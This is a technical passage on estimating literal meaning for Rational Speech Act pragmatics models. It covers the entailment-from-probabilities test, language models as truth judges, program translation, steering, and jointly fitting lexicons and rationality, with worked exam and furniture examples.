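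The original proof wrongly assumed that two quantities with equal averages are equal in every state. That step works for authors who choose at random, because requiring y to be true can only remove terms from the sum. But an informative author is especially likely to write y where it is true, which can make up for the states where it is false. For instance, suppose y is true in 1% of the cases where an author has written x, and in those cases the author is a hundred times as likely to write y as to stop. If authors stop equally often in all cases, y follows x as often as the text ends there, just as it would if y were redundant and had no extra cost.

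Authors who misjudge what their listeners expect can produce a false positive even without a near-contradiction. In the exam example, suppose classes where everyone passed outnumber those where only some did by 11 to 8, but authors still assume listeners find the two equally likely. The ratio for "all" after "some" then rises from 0.84 to exactly 1, so "some" wrongly passes the test for entailing "all".

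Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. A test for entailment exists for any kind of author, provided that any change in the entailments between sentences would change the probability of at least one text. This condition is weak, and human authors very likely meet it. But the proof doesn't identify the test or establish whether anyone could compute it.

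### How much text the test needs

Counting how often sentences occur in a collection of texts is the most direct way to estimate these probabilities. Long sentences are rare, so the amount of text required grows quickly with their length. For sentences of k words, Merrill and colleagues estimated that the number of training sentences needed is about

$$\frac{128 \cdot 21^{\,k+1}}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

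Here δ is roughly the acceptable chance of failure and is set at 0.1. The test's score is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second, and ε, the permitted error in that score, is 1. The 21 comes from an estimate that predicting the next English word is about as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely words. Each extra word in the sentences therefore multiplies the requirement by 21.

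Recovering entailment between four-word sentences takes about 10^10 training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For ten-word sentences, it takes about 10^17, or ten million times as many.

Even these figures may be too low for a case like "some" and "all". In the table above, the scores for the two pairs without entailment differ from zero by only about 0.15 and 0.17, so an error of 1 would hide the difference. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 would require 100 times as much text.

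A language model might avoid the problem because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. However, the test requires the probability of a text in which the same sentence appears twice in a row. Writers seldom repeat sentences this way, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still estimate the probabilities of such texts badly. If the cost of each sentence were known, a simpler form of the test could omit the repetition.

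Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with three states and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of states. They generated up to 10 million texts from a simulated S1 with α = 5, then estimated the texts' probabilities both by counting whole texts and with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two. On about 1.1 million pairs of texts, the score was much closer to zero on average when the first text entailed the second. The trigram model was better at separating entailing from non-entailing pairs and at handling longer texts.

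So literal meaning can sometimes be recovered from text that RSA speakers wrote. The experiment was a favourable case, though, because those speakers matched the theory exactly and the language was tiny.

### The test on real language models

The 2024 paper applied the test to English sentences and to models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. For each pair of sentences, it computed

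$$\hat{E}(x,y)=\log p(xy)-\log p(x\$)-\log p(yy)+\log p(y\$)$$

A score of zero should indicate entailment. Merrill and colleagues expected higher scores for pairs without entailment, since authors who avoid redundancy prefer to add something new. They measured how well the score ranked entailed pairs against the rest on four large sets of sentence pairs that crowd workers helped create.

The score separated the groups better than both chance and a baseline designed to pick up differences in sentence length, but in the opposite direction. Sentences entailed by the first scored higher than sentences that weren't. The pattern was similar when the team left out contradictions, so they can't explain it. The reversed test generally worked better with models that were better at predicting web text. It also improved over the training of Pythia-12b, a model whose developers published copies from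 successive stages.

To check the reversal, the team also fitted weights for the four log-probabilities to labelled examples. The fitted weights were broadly consistent with the reversed test, although the two terms for texts that start with y mattered less. Language models tend to copy from their context, so they may overestimate how likely a sentence is to occur twice.

The results were less uniform on small sets of made-up sentences, each built to test one construction.

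| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" and "or" | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | reversed |
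| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | reversed |
| Indirect objects | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | reversed |

The quantifier result is not very informative, although it looks like the most relevant one for RSA. The sentence that isn't entailed, "None of the crops failed", contradicts the first one. A Gricean speaker would avoid a contradiction even more than a redundant sentence, so the original theory also predicts that it scores lower. The set contains no pair that starts from "some" and continues with "all" or "not all", which a modeller worried about double-counting would need. The sentences with "or" and "at least" come closer to a scalar implicature because they follow a stronger statement with a weaker one, and the original theory did better on them.

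Merrill and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that writers don't only minimise redundancy. The scores alone don't support so strong a conclusion. The original theorem says that entailed pairs score zero, but it doesn't require all other pairs to score above zero. In the exam example, with a perfectly Gricean speaker, "all" scores below zero after "some", and "not all" scores above zero.

Other explanations don't involve what writers intend. A sentence that follows from another often reuses its words and stays on its topic, and a language model may find it more probable for that reason alone. This can't be the full explanation, since "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" both reuse the words of "Olivia saw Mia", though only the first follows from it. Systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal, as the paper notes.

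### How redundant people are

Human text provides stronger evidence against the Gricean speaker. Merrill and colleagues searched six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and an online question-and-answer site for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They kept the cases that two separate entailment classifiers agreed on, then removed mistakes by hand.

| Source | Sentences entailed by the preceding five |
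|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

The researchers assumed that the writer of each redundant sentence could have written another of the same length that conveyed 10 nats of information. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A Gricean speaker would then choose the redundant sentence at most about once in 22,000 times. The observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher. The comparison is rough, but only a large error could explain a gap of that size.

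About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. After several sentences criticizing a restaurant's oysters, one reviewer ended with "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Sorting the examples involved some judgement, but an author who never says what the reader already knows would write neither kind of sentence.

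### Two ways to allow for redundancy

Writers might repeat themselves because readers sometimes miss a sentence. Merrill and colleagues modelled such a noise-tolerant speaker and adapted the test by repeating the first sentence until the listener has almost certainly taken it in. If a listener misses each sentence 10% of the time, the chance of missing all five copies is one in 100,000. Further redundancy should then be as pointless as it is for a Gricean speaker, and the test should work in its original direction.

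With five copies, the test was still reversed, and the reversed version detected entailment better than before. Adding blank spaces instead of the extra copies also improved the results, by nearly as much on many of the datasets. The improvement therefore probably came from the extra computation a model performs on a longer input, not from a better account of authors.

Their other proposal is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process. The cost of a sentence then depends on what came before it. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which x reduces the cost of y. The score becomes

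$$\hat{E}(x,y)=E(x,y)+\Delta(x,y)-\Delta(y,y)$$

where E(x, y) is the score that the original theory predicts. If sentences usually make their own consequences much easier to process, Δ(x, y) is large for entailed pairs and can push them above the others. This could also explain why "or" is an exception. "I saw James or Olivia" brings in a person the first sentence didn't mention, so the first sentence does little to prepare the reader for it.

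The account predicts that irrelevant material will weaken the effect. For example, adding "James lives in Tokyo" to "Olivia lives in Paris" should lower the score for "Olivia lives in France". As the team added such distractors, the score fell in all the models of about 70 billion parameters, but less consistently in smaller ones. The team calls this weak evidence. Distractors also move the relevant sentence further back in the text, which might lower the score for other reasons.

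Even if the account is right, a score of zero no longer indicates entailment, because the score also depends on how much each sentence reduces the cost of the next. Someone using the test would have to know these reductions or choose a threshold from examples whose entailments they already knew.

### From entailments to a truth table

An RSA base needs a truth table as well as entailments. *Modeling pragmatic inference*, a programming tutorial, gives one for the statements that "all", "some" or "none" of three apples are red. The table covers zero to three red apples and marks "some" as true when at least one is red.

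Knowing that "all" entails "some" isn't enough to reconstruct the table, because the entailment would also hold if "some" meant "at least two". With equal priors, no utterance costs and α at 1, RSA's pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of 89% with the tutorial's table, but 75% if "some" means "at least two".

Entailment can fill in the table if there is a sentence that fully describes each state. Write d(s) for the description of state s. Then

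$$T(u,s)=1 \iff d(s) \text{ entails } u$$

"Exactly one apple is red" entails "some apples are red", so "some" is true in the state with one red apple. If "some" meant "at least two", this entailment would fail. A table for 3 utterances and 4 states requires 12 such tests. Less artificial situations would need long descriptions, and the probabilities of long sentences are the hardest to estimate.

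An occasional wrong answer could also do more harm than double-counting. In the exam example, the most important entry is whether "all students passed" entails "some students passed". If the test misses this entailment, "some" is false in the base whenever everyone passed. The base then rules out "all passed" given "some", and RSA can't restore that state.

The modeller must also decide which direction of the score indicates entailment. The original direction worked for "or" and the reversed one for passives, and no theory yet predicts which applies to a new construction. Labelled examples can settle this, but the labels must come from people or from asking a language model directly whether a sentence is true. Learning word meanings by fitting an RSA model to people's choices has the same difficulty, because it also assumes how speakers turn meanings into words. If that assumption leaves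 out emphasis and summaries, the error may end up in the fitted meanings.

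## Asking a model for literal meaning

A more direct way to fill in the truth table is to ask a language model whether each utterance is true in each state. Small open models answer literally for "some", but they are less reliable for other words, and one wrong answer can put an implicature back into the base. Hand-written rules avoid this problem wherever someone can write them. A modeller can also have the language model translate sentences into a formal language, or push it towards literal readings by having it think longer or by changing its internal activations.

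### Is "some" true when everyone passed?

The crucial case in the exam example is the one where all the students passed, because "some students passed" is still literally true. If the model answers no for that case, the truth table gets a 0 in that cell, and L0 rules out "all passed" given "some". L0 then gives "not all" a probability of 100%, which no further RSA reasoning can lower. The implicature is now in the table in its strongest form, recorded as if it were a plain truth condition.

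The model may also be unsure. Let t be the probability it gives to "true", and suppose the modeller enters t in the table instead of 1. After hearing "some", L0 gives "not all" a probability of 1/(1 + t). With α at 1, one round of RSA then gives "not all" odds of

$$\frac{1}{t}+2$$

| Probability that "some" is true when all passed | Base's probability of "not all" | After RSA, α = 1 | After RSA, α = 4 |
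|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 92% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) put this kind of question to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one scenario, a card has five hearts, all red, and the model has to say whether "Some of the hearts were red" is true, false or neither. The prompt told the models to act as strict logicians. When they answered directly, all seven accepted "some" in all 100 scenarios, as a literal base requires.

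When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 failed to call the sentence true in 15% of scenarios and DeepSeek's model in 14%. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to work out whether all, some or none of the group had the property, and "some" in that list already means "not all".

A rejection rate of 15%, which corresponds to 0.85 in the table, can hide larger errors in individual scenarios. If the model always rejects the same 15 scenarios out of 100, the base completely excludes "all" in those 15 and is literal in the other 85. A modeller should therefore look at the answers item by item.

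### The same models on "the"

A model that passes the test on "some" may still be an unreliable judge of whether other sentences are true. Suppose three of five patients improved. Adults often judge "The patients improved" neither completely true nor completely false, and say the same of "The patients didn't improve". When Nakshbandi and colleagues' models answered directly, they gave "neither" for both sentences in only 5% of scenarios on average, and called the negative sentence false 84% of the time. Even if a model did answer "neither", the modeller would have to choose a value for it, because an ordinary RSA truth table has none.

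The answers also varied in ways that resemble everyday usage, where people tolerate exceptions when they talk about groups. The models accepted the positive sentence in 25% of scenarios where all but one member of the group fit the description, compared with 9% where about half did. They accepted it in 23% of scenarios about actions, such as barking, but in 2% of those about properties, such as being red. So asking for "true" or "false" doesn't stop everyday usage from affecting the answers.

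Linguists also disagree about what the literal answer should be. Nakshbandi and colleagues describe one account in which "the patients" literally means "some of the patients", and listeners strengthen it to "all" by implicature. Under that account, but not under others, a model that calls "The patients improved" false when three of five patients improved would be putting an implicature into the base.

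### Better at intuitions than at truth

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, tested a language model as a judge of literal truth within SAGE, a framework that divides pragmatic reasoning into explicit steps and gives some of them to a language model. In one task, the program has to describe a scene, such as a small red block in front of a green wall, in a way that distinguishes it from similar scenes. GPT-3.5 proposes descriptions and then judges which scenes each one is true of.

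The prompt gives a full account of the scene and asks whether the description contains only information that is also in that account. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried asking about truth, logical compatibility, contradictions and new information, but this wording gave the most reliable answers. They chose it to draw on the model's intuitive knowledge of language, which is risky for "some". If the model takes "some students passed" to convey that not all did, the sentence contains information that is missing from "all students passed", so the model will answer no and the table entry will be 0.

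The judge was right 82% of the time on a test of 39 pairs from standard inference datasets and 12 sentences written to resemble the task. A different component, which ranked situations by how typical they are, was right in 92.5% of 62 cases. These samples are small and the items differ, so the gap could be partly chance. But the results from a third component fit the same pattern. When used to check whether a speaker had broken any of Grice's rules of conversation, it marked nearly every rule as broken, while people were more reluctant to do so.

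Tsvilodub and colleagues concluded that language models are better at intuitive judgements than at theoretically defined ones. This is a problem for RSA because L0 needs theoretically defined judgements. A literal base has to accept "some elephants are mammals", which many adults reject. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer plain mistakes. However, a model that improves by matching people's intuitions more closely could become a worse literal base.

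Errors also accumulate across a table. If each answer has an 82% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a table with three utterances and four states has only a 9% chance of being entirely right. SAGE could tolerate mistakes in its description task because it worked in a loop. With four similar scenes to rule out, it often had a good enough description after one round, by human judgement, but failed to detect this and added more detail, and the final descriptions were still good. An RSA model has no such loop, so a wrong entry in its truth table stays there.

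As one remedy, Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest training a small model specifically to judge literal truth. True-or-false labels from ordinary people would reflect implicatures as well as literal meaning, so it would be safer to generate the training examples from templates whose truth conditions the researchers already know.

### Rules for meaning and a model for the rest

The researcher can also keep the hand-written truth table and let the language model supply only the alternatives, the priors or the costs. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared the two kinds of base in an early experiment with Llama-3-8B. Each game had seven pieces of furniture that differed in type, size, colour and the direction they faced. Under the hand-written rule, a description is true of an object unless it mentions a feature the object lacks, so "a green thing" is false of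 a grey chair. In the other version, Llama answered whether a description fitted an object, and its probability of "yes" went into the table:

$$T(u,s)=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid u,s)}{P(\text{yes}\mid u,s)+P(\text{no}\mid u,s)}$$

Jian and Siddharth built a pragmatic speaker on each base, then correlated its scores for different descriptions with the probabilities Llama assigned to those descriptions when it was the speaker. The Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order.

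| Source of meaning | Accuracy of truth judgements | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 99.9% | 0.303 | 0.736 |
| Llama's answers | 97.3% | 0.291 | 0.606 |

The rule gave the closer match on both measures. This is a little surprising, because Llama supplied both the truth judgements and the speaker probabilities in the second row, and any quirks they shared should have raised the correlation. Errors in the truth judgements may have lowered it by more. The comparison doesn't show which base better predicts human listeners, since none took part.

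Even accurate graded answers can weaken a literal base. Suppose a description fits only one of the seven objects, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 for that object and 0.02 for each of the others. Because the six small errors add up, L0 assigns the right object a probability of only about 0.89, whereas the rule would assign it 1.

For "some", "all", numbers and other words with agreed truth conditions, rules are the better choice. Hand-written meanings also matched people best in the price and café experiments. But rules have limited coverage. Jian and Siddharth's rule works because their furniture has a fixed list of features, and it couldn't determine whether "the comfortable one" is true of a particular chair. A modeller who uses rules for meaning can also still count a prior or a cost twice.

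### Translating the sentence into a program

Translation offers wider coverage. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes representing thought as probabilistic programs and translating language into them. Such a program contains a model of how the world might be, the evidence to take into account, and a question. For an exam with four students, the world model might give each student an 80% chance of passing. The sentence "some students passed" supplies the evidence, and the question is whether all four passed.

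A literal translation of the evidence would be `passed >= 1`. The program then gives "not all" a probability of 59%, almost the same as before conditioning on the sentence. A pragmatic translation would be `passed >= 1 and passed < 4`, which raises the probability to 100%. So a translation can carry an implicature, but anyone who can read the program will see it. Translation also needs only one answer per sentence. The program applies the same condition in every state, which avoids the contradictions that can arise when a model judges the states one at a time.

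An implicature is harder to spot when it enters through the world model. People tend to say "some students passed" when failure is a real possibility. A language model given the sentence first might therefore set each student's chance of passing at only 50%. The condition `passed >= 1` is still literal, but the program now assigns "not all" a probability of 93%. The modeller can prevent this by having the language model write the world model before it is given the sentence.

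The closest evidence on how often models produce each kind of translation comes from ordinary prose. When the models Nakshbandi and colleagues tested reasoned step by step about sentences like "The cows are in the barn", they often restated the sentence first. In 92% of the cases where they then judged it false, they had restated it as a claim about all the cows. In 48% of the cases where they judged a negative sentence false, they had restated it as a claim that none of the cows were in the barn. The instructions mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which may have encouraged this. The restatements still show that a model can settle on a stronger meaning before any formal reasoning starts.

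A modeller can show the translator a worked example in which "some" becomes "at least one". This should help with "some", but it amounts to writing the rule for that word by hand.

### Longer thinking and steering

Longer thinking makes most models read "some" more literally, but it doesn't have this effect on every word. Kou and colleagues also tested modal verbs, such as "may" and "must", and OLMo-3-32B-Think drew the pragmatic inference from them 30 percentage points more often with thinking. On scales such as "good" and "excellent", thinking raised the rate of pragmatic readings by 42 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 21 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were yes-or-no questions in which "yes" was the pragmatic answer, so a growing preference for "yes" may explain part of the increase. Still, turning on thinking to make the base read "some" literally could also make it read "good" more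 pragmatically.

Steering changes a model's internal representations directly. In the steering study described earlier, Cho took the difference between the representations of two sentences:

$$v = h(\text{“Not all pets…”}) - h(\text{“All pets…”})$$

Adding a multiple of v to the representation of "Some pets…" moves it towards the pragmatic reading. Subtracting v would move "some" towards "all", which is a stronger claim than the literal reading, "some and possibly all". A direction for literal meaning would have to come from a different contrast, such as "some and possibly all pets" against "some but not all pets".

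Cho also changed stored copies of the representations without feeding them back into the model. The experiment therefore measured which sentence a changed representation resembled, and doesn't show how a steered model would answer a question. A steered model used as the literal base would also need different amounts of steering for different words, because the inference is stronger for some words than for others.

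### Testing whether a base is literal

A simple check is whether the base labels "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did" as consistent. It should also label "All students passed; in fact, some of them didn't" as inconsistent, because a model that labels everything consistent would pass the first part. The check detects a base that includes "not all" in the literal meaning of "some". It can't detect a base that has absorbed only part of the inference, because people who infer "not all" from "some" also accept "in fact, all of them did".

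A stricter check uses the definition of L0. Hearing an utterance should rule out the states in which it is false and leave the odds between the remaining states unchanged:

$$\frac{L_0(s_1\mid u)}{L_0(s_2\mid u)}=\frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}\quad\text{if } u \text{ is true in both } s_1 \text{ and } s_2$$

Suppose that, before it is given a sentence, the model assigns 60% to "some but not all passed", 30% to "all passed" and 10% to "nobody passed". The odds between the first two are 2 to 1. After "some students passed", a literal base should assign them 67% and 33%, which keeps the odds at 2 to 1. If the model assigns them 90% and 10%, the word "some" has raised the odds by a factor of 4.5, to 9 to 1. A full round of RSA in the exam example, with α at 1, raises the odds by a factor of 3. This check also separates the implicature from the prior, because it compares the model's answers with and without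 the sentence.

The truth of a sentence also doesn't depend on what else the speaker could have said. In the bakery example, "apple pie" is literally true of the crumb-topped pie whether or not there is a plain one on the menu. If the model's answer changes when the plain pie appears, the base is already comparing alternatives, which is S1's job. What the speaker knows shouldn't affect the answer either. "Some students passed" is true when everyone passed, even if the speaker has seen only one result. Passing this last check is weaker evidence that the model is judging literal meaning, because the answers of most models that Kou and colleagues tested changed little with what speakers knew, even when they should have.

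The checks should cover more than one pair of words. Cho notes that earlier work often evaluated models only on "some" and "all". Cho's steering dataset sorts 121 pairs into five grades by how strong the inference is. A modeller could test one pair from each grade, such as "possible"/"certain", "warm"/"hot", "good"/"excellent", "funny"/"hilarious" and "intelligent"/"brilliant". In all five pairs, a literal base should accept the weaker word wherever the stronger one is true.

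Negative sentences need their own test items. "Not all students passed" suggests that some did, but it is literally true if nobody passed. The modeller should also word each question two ways, so that the literal answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Qwen3-8B's answers to reversed questions showed that a base that looks literal under one wording may only be biased toward one answer.

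## Fitting the literal base and the strength of reasoning together

A modeller can also infer a literal base from what people write, by assuming that an RSA speaker wrote it and searching for the base that would lead such a speaker to do so. In games with colours and shapes, learning a base through the RSA steps has produced more accurate listeners than adding the steps after training. However, the meanings recovered this way depend on the α the modeller assumes. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the pragmatic base and weaken the reasoning on top of it.

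### Running the exam example backwards

For a single probability, the modeller can invert the rule for one round of RSA. Let x′ be the probability of "all passed" that a fully pragmatic listener gives after "some". With α at 1, the base beneath it has

$$x = \frac{1}{1/x' - 2}$$

A model that gives "not all" 75% has an x′ of 1/4, so x is 1/2, which is the literal value. The inversion goes wrong if the model has absorbed only part of the inference. Qwen3-8B's answers without thinking corresponded to 69.4%, and inverting that gives a base with only 21% for "not all", as if the literal meaning of "some" favored "all". Inverting 60% gives an x of 2, which isn't a probability. One round with α at 1 always gives "not all" at least 67% in this example, whatever the base.

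Fitting is more flexible, because it looks for the base that makes a whole set of observations most probable. Suppose that when everyone passed, people said "some" on a share q of occasions. The average log-probability that the model gives to their choices has the slope

$$\frac{d}{d\ln x} = \alpha\left(q - \frac{x^\alpha}{1+x^\alpha}\right)$$

The fraction is how often the model's speaker says "some" in that state. If q is 1/3, α is 1 and the fit starts from a pragmatic base with x at 1/4, the model predicts "some" only 20% of the time. The slope is positive, so training raises x until it reaches 1/2, where the prediction matches q. The base no longer contains the implicature because the speaker layer now supplies it. A base trained directly as a listener on the same people's sentences would settle at 1/4.

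### A lexicon learned from furniture

Monroe and Potts applied this idea to a collection of 780 descriptions of furniture and people. Each participant had described one item among eight, for example as "blue fan small", and the model had to predict which attributes they mentioned.

The lexicon starts out unknown. A list of features, φ(s, u), records which attributes of the object occur together with which attributes in the description. It includes sensible pairs, such as a blue object and "blue", and useless ones, such as a small object and "blue". Each pair has an adjustable weight in θ. The recursion begins with a literal speaker and has two more layers, with α at 1, equal priors and no costs:

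$$S_0(u\mid s) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,u)}, \qquad L_1(s\mid u)\propto S_0(u\mid s), \qquad S_1(u\mid s)\propto L_1(s\mid u)$$

Training adjusts θ to raise the probability that S1, the top layer, gives to the descriptions people wrote, with a penalty on large weights. To find out how a change in θ affects S1, the program works through the layers:

$$\nabla \ln S_0(u\mid s) = \phi(s,u) - \sum_{u'} S_0(u'\mid s)\,\phi(s,u')$$

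$$\nabla \ln L_1(s\mid u) = \nabla \ln S_0(u\mid s) - \sum_{s'} L_1(s'\mid u)\,\nabla \ln S_0(u\mid s')$$

$$\nabla \ln S_1(u\mid s) = \nabla \ln L_1(s\mid u) - \sum_{u'} S_1(u'\mid s)\,\nabla \ln L_1(s\mid u')$$

Each line subtracts the layer's expected value from the observed value. A description that also fits the other objects therefore changes the weights differently from one that singles out its target. In a small demonstration, the task was to distinguish a person with glasses from a person without them. For both "person" and "glasses", the weight linking the word to wearing glasses, which was true only of the target, increased more than the weight linking it to being a person, which was true of both people.

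After two examples in which nobody had both a beard and glasses, the model in the demonstration also mistakenly learned that "beard" could indicate a lack of glasses. Its weights record useful associations. More data should bring these closer to truth conditions, but the method doesn't require them to match.

In Monroe and Potts's experiments, RSA with a hand-written lexicon predicted the exact set of attributes 2.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% for a learned literal speaker and 17.9% for a speaker learned through RSA. Adding features for habits such as mentioning a colour whether or not it helps raised the two learned speakers' scores to 23.3% and 25.3%. Without those features, the speaker learned through RSA used too few colour words and too few nouns such as "chair". The model needs to represent people's redundancy separately, or fitting will adjust word meanings to account for it.

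### Learning from words nobody used

The furniture experiment didn't include a literal speaker with RSA added after training, so it can't show whether it matters when RSA is added. *Learning from omission* (McDowell and Goodman, 2019) made that comparison for listeners, using 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and 10,666 rounds of a harder game with three-by-three grids of colours.

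A neural network supplied the truth table. For utterance u and object s it gave a value T_θ(u, s) between 0 and 1, and a separate language model proposed alternatives. The full model was L1 on top of S1 on top of L0, and training raised the probability L1 gave to the right object. That quantity splits into

$$\ln L_1(s\mid u)=\alpha\big[\ln T_\theta(u,s)-\ln Z_0(u)\big]-\ln Z_S(s)-\ln Z_L(u)+\text{constant}$$

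where Z₀, Z_S and Z_L are the totals that make the probabilities in L0, S1 and L1 add up to one.

If the speaker says "dark blue" when the shorter "blue" was available, the bracket makes "dark blue" truer of the target than of the other two colours. The term with Z_S favours meanings under which the alternatives would have identified the target less well. Training can achieve this by making "blue" truer of the other colours, so the network learns about "blue" even though the speaker didn't say it. The last term lowers the probability that a speaker would have said "dark blue" for one of the other colours.

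| How the base was trained | RSA in the test | Colours | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without RSA | no | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| Without RSA | yes | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Through RSA | yes | 87.7% | 62.0% |

People scored about 90% on colours and 93% on grids. In the middle row, RSA was added to a base trained on descriptions by people who could see every option, which is the arrangement that risks double-counting. Adding RSA barely improved the score there, but it gained about 4 points in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the base had seen each colour alone. The difference is consistent with the first base having already learned the inference, but it's only suggestive because the two studies used different versions of the colour data and very different values of α (8 and 1.17).

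The gain in the bottom row may have another cause. Training through RSA helped most when there was little data, and McDowell and Goodman suggest that it also smooths out chance irregularities in the training examples. It does not always give better results. When Hu and colleagues fitted a base through RSA for comparison, it reached 85.7%, below the 87.3% they got by adding RSA to the base trained on isolated colours.

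McDowell and Goodman also mapped the shades that each learned word covered. Words trained through RSA, such as "green", covered more shades. A literal base should have loose meanings like these, because RSA reasoning can then narrow them.

### Learners and speakers at different depths

With human data, nobody knows the true lexicon or how deeply the speakers reasoned. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, removed both unknowns by simulating the speakers. Each speaker picked out one image from a set by naming its colour, its shape or both, with a vocabulary of six colour words and five shape words.

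One kind of speaker, S1, chose words for a literal listener, and the other chose words for the pragmatic listener, L1. (The paper numbers the layers differently, calling the second speaker S3 and the pragmatic listener L2.) The learners were neural networks that had to work out what the words meant, either as literal listeners or through the RSA steps of L1. The table shows their accuracy with five images in a test where S1 was always the speaker.

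| Learner | Learned from S1 | Learned from the deeper speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| L1 | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Reasoning during learning raised accuracy by 4.1 points with either teacher. Naszádi and colleagues also tested a literal learner that had trained on easier games with three images, adding the reasoning only at test time. Its accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.6% with S1 and from 80.5% to 81.2% with the deeper speaker. The starting scores aren't comparable with those in the table, but the gains follow McDowell and Goodman's pattern.

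Both learners did better with S1 as their teacher than with the deeper speaker. The deeper speaker relied on the listener to infer more, so its messages were shorter (1.09 words on average, compared with 1.24 for S1) and taught less about colours and shapes. No learner modelled a speaker deeper than S1, so even L1 underestimated the depth of the deeper speaker's reasoning.

These simulations are the most favourable case for the method, since RSA produced the data. They measured accuracy, so they can't show whether any listener was overconfident. The simulated speaker also compared every possible message, which Naszádi and colleagues note is intractable with a larger vocabulary. A language model fitted this way would have to compare only a sample of alternatives, and near-copies in the sample would distort the meanings it learned.

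### Many bases fit the same data

In the exam example, the fit found the literal base because α was fixed at 1. If α is also unknown, the fit has no unique solution, because L1's odds of "not all" are 1/x^α + 1 and the speaker's choices when everyone passed also depend only on x^α. An observed 75% for "not all" gives x^α = 1/2, which many pairs of x and α satisfy.

| α | Base's probability of "not all" | After one round |
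|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 8 | 8% | 75% |

In the top row, the base already contains the implicature and the reasoning leaves it unchanged. In the second row, the base is literal and the reasoning produces the whole implicature. More observations of the same kind, however many, would not favour either row. The bottom row, which uses McDowell and Goodman's α, suggests that their wide meanings may partly reflect the strong reasoning they assumed, since a speaker with a high α needs a loose base to produce ordinary inferences.

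Assumptions about meaning can settle the choice of x and α. If "some" must be completely true when some but not all passed, x can't exceed 1/2, which rules out every α above 1. If it must also be either true or false when everyone passed, only x = 1/2 and α = 1 remain. A modeller who writes a truth table by hand makes both assumptions automatically, but one who uses a neural network with graded truth values makes neither. Convention can also settle the choice. Scontras and colleagues observe that α tends to be at least 1 in practice, and a modeller who follows this convention excludes the top row without testing it.

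Adding alternatives helps distinguish a literal base from a pragmatic one only if the costs of those alternatives are known. Suppose the speaker can also say "some but not all students passed". With a literal base, α at 1 and a cost of 1.39 for that sentence, the probability of "not all" after plain "some" is 67%. A pragmatic base with α at 0.5 and a cost of 1.67 gives the same probability and the same speaker choices.

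Measuring α separately would help, but it's hard. Scontras and colleagues warn that telling participants a speaker is more or less rational may prompt unintended inferences. Borrowing α from a picture game assumes that the value carries over, yet Franke and Degen's estimates differed between listeners and speakers within one game. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) likewise fits a separate pair of parameters to each of two conditions of a reference game.

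A better experiment would remove "all" from the speaker's options, leaving only "some" and silence. Suppose silence carries no information and neither option has an utterance cost. The literal base with α at 1 then predicts 50% for "not all", because the speaker had no stronger word available. The pragmatic base with α at 0.5 predicts 57%. About 400 independent yes-or-no answers would usually be enough to distinguish these predictions, provided that listeners believed the speaker had only those two options.

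### Whether there is a literal layer to recover

So far, fitting has assumed that "some" has one literal meaning, which the speaker and listener share before any reasoning starts. *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2016) drops that assumption. In its model, the listener works out what the words mean and what the speaker intends at the same time, so pragmatic inference partly determines semantic content.

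They did this because ordinary RSA can't derive certain inferences. "Some or all of the students passed" is true in exactly the same states as "some of the students passed", but the shorter sentence suggests that not all passed, while the longer one suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether all did. Giving the longer sentence a higher utterance cost doesn't help, because the cost cancels when the listener compares states.

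Lexical uncertainty, as Bergen and colleagues call their addition, replaces the truth table with several candidates. Each candidate lexicon, written ℒ, may narrow a word's basic meaning but not contradict it. The listener averages over them:

$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\sum_{\mathcal{L}} P(\mathcal{L})\,S_1(u\mid s,\mathcal{L})$$

In the exam example, "some" could keep its basic meaning, narrow to "some but not all", or narrow to "all". These three meanings are equally likely at first, and the speaker can use a heavily penalized empty message when no other message is true.

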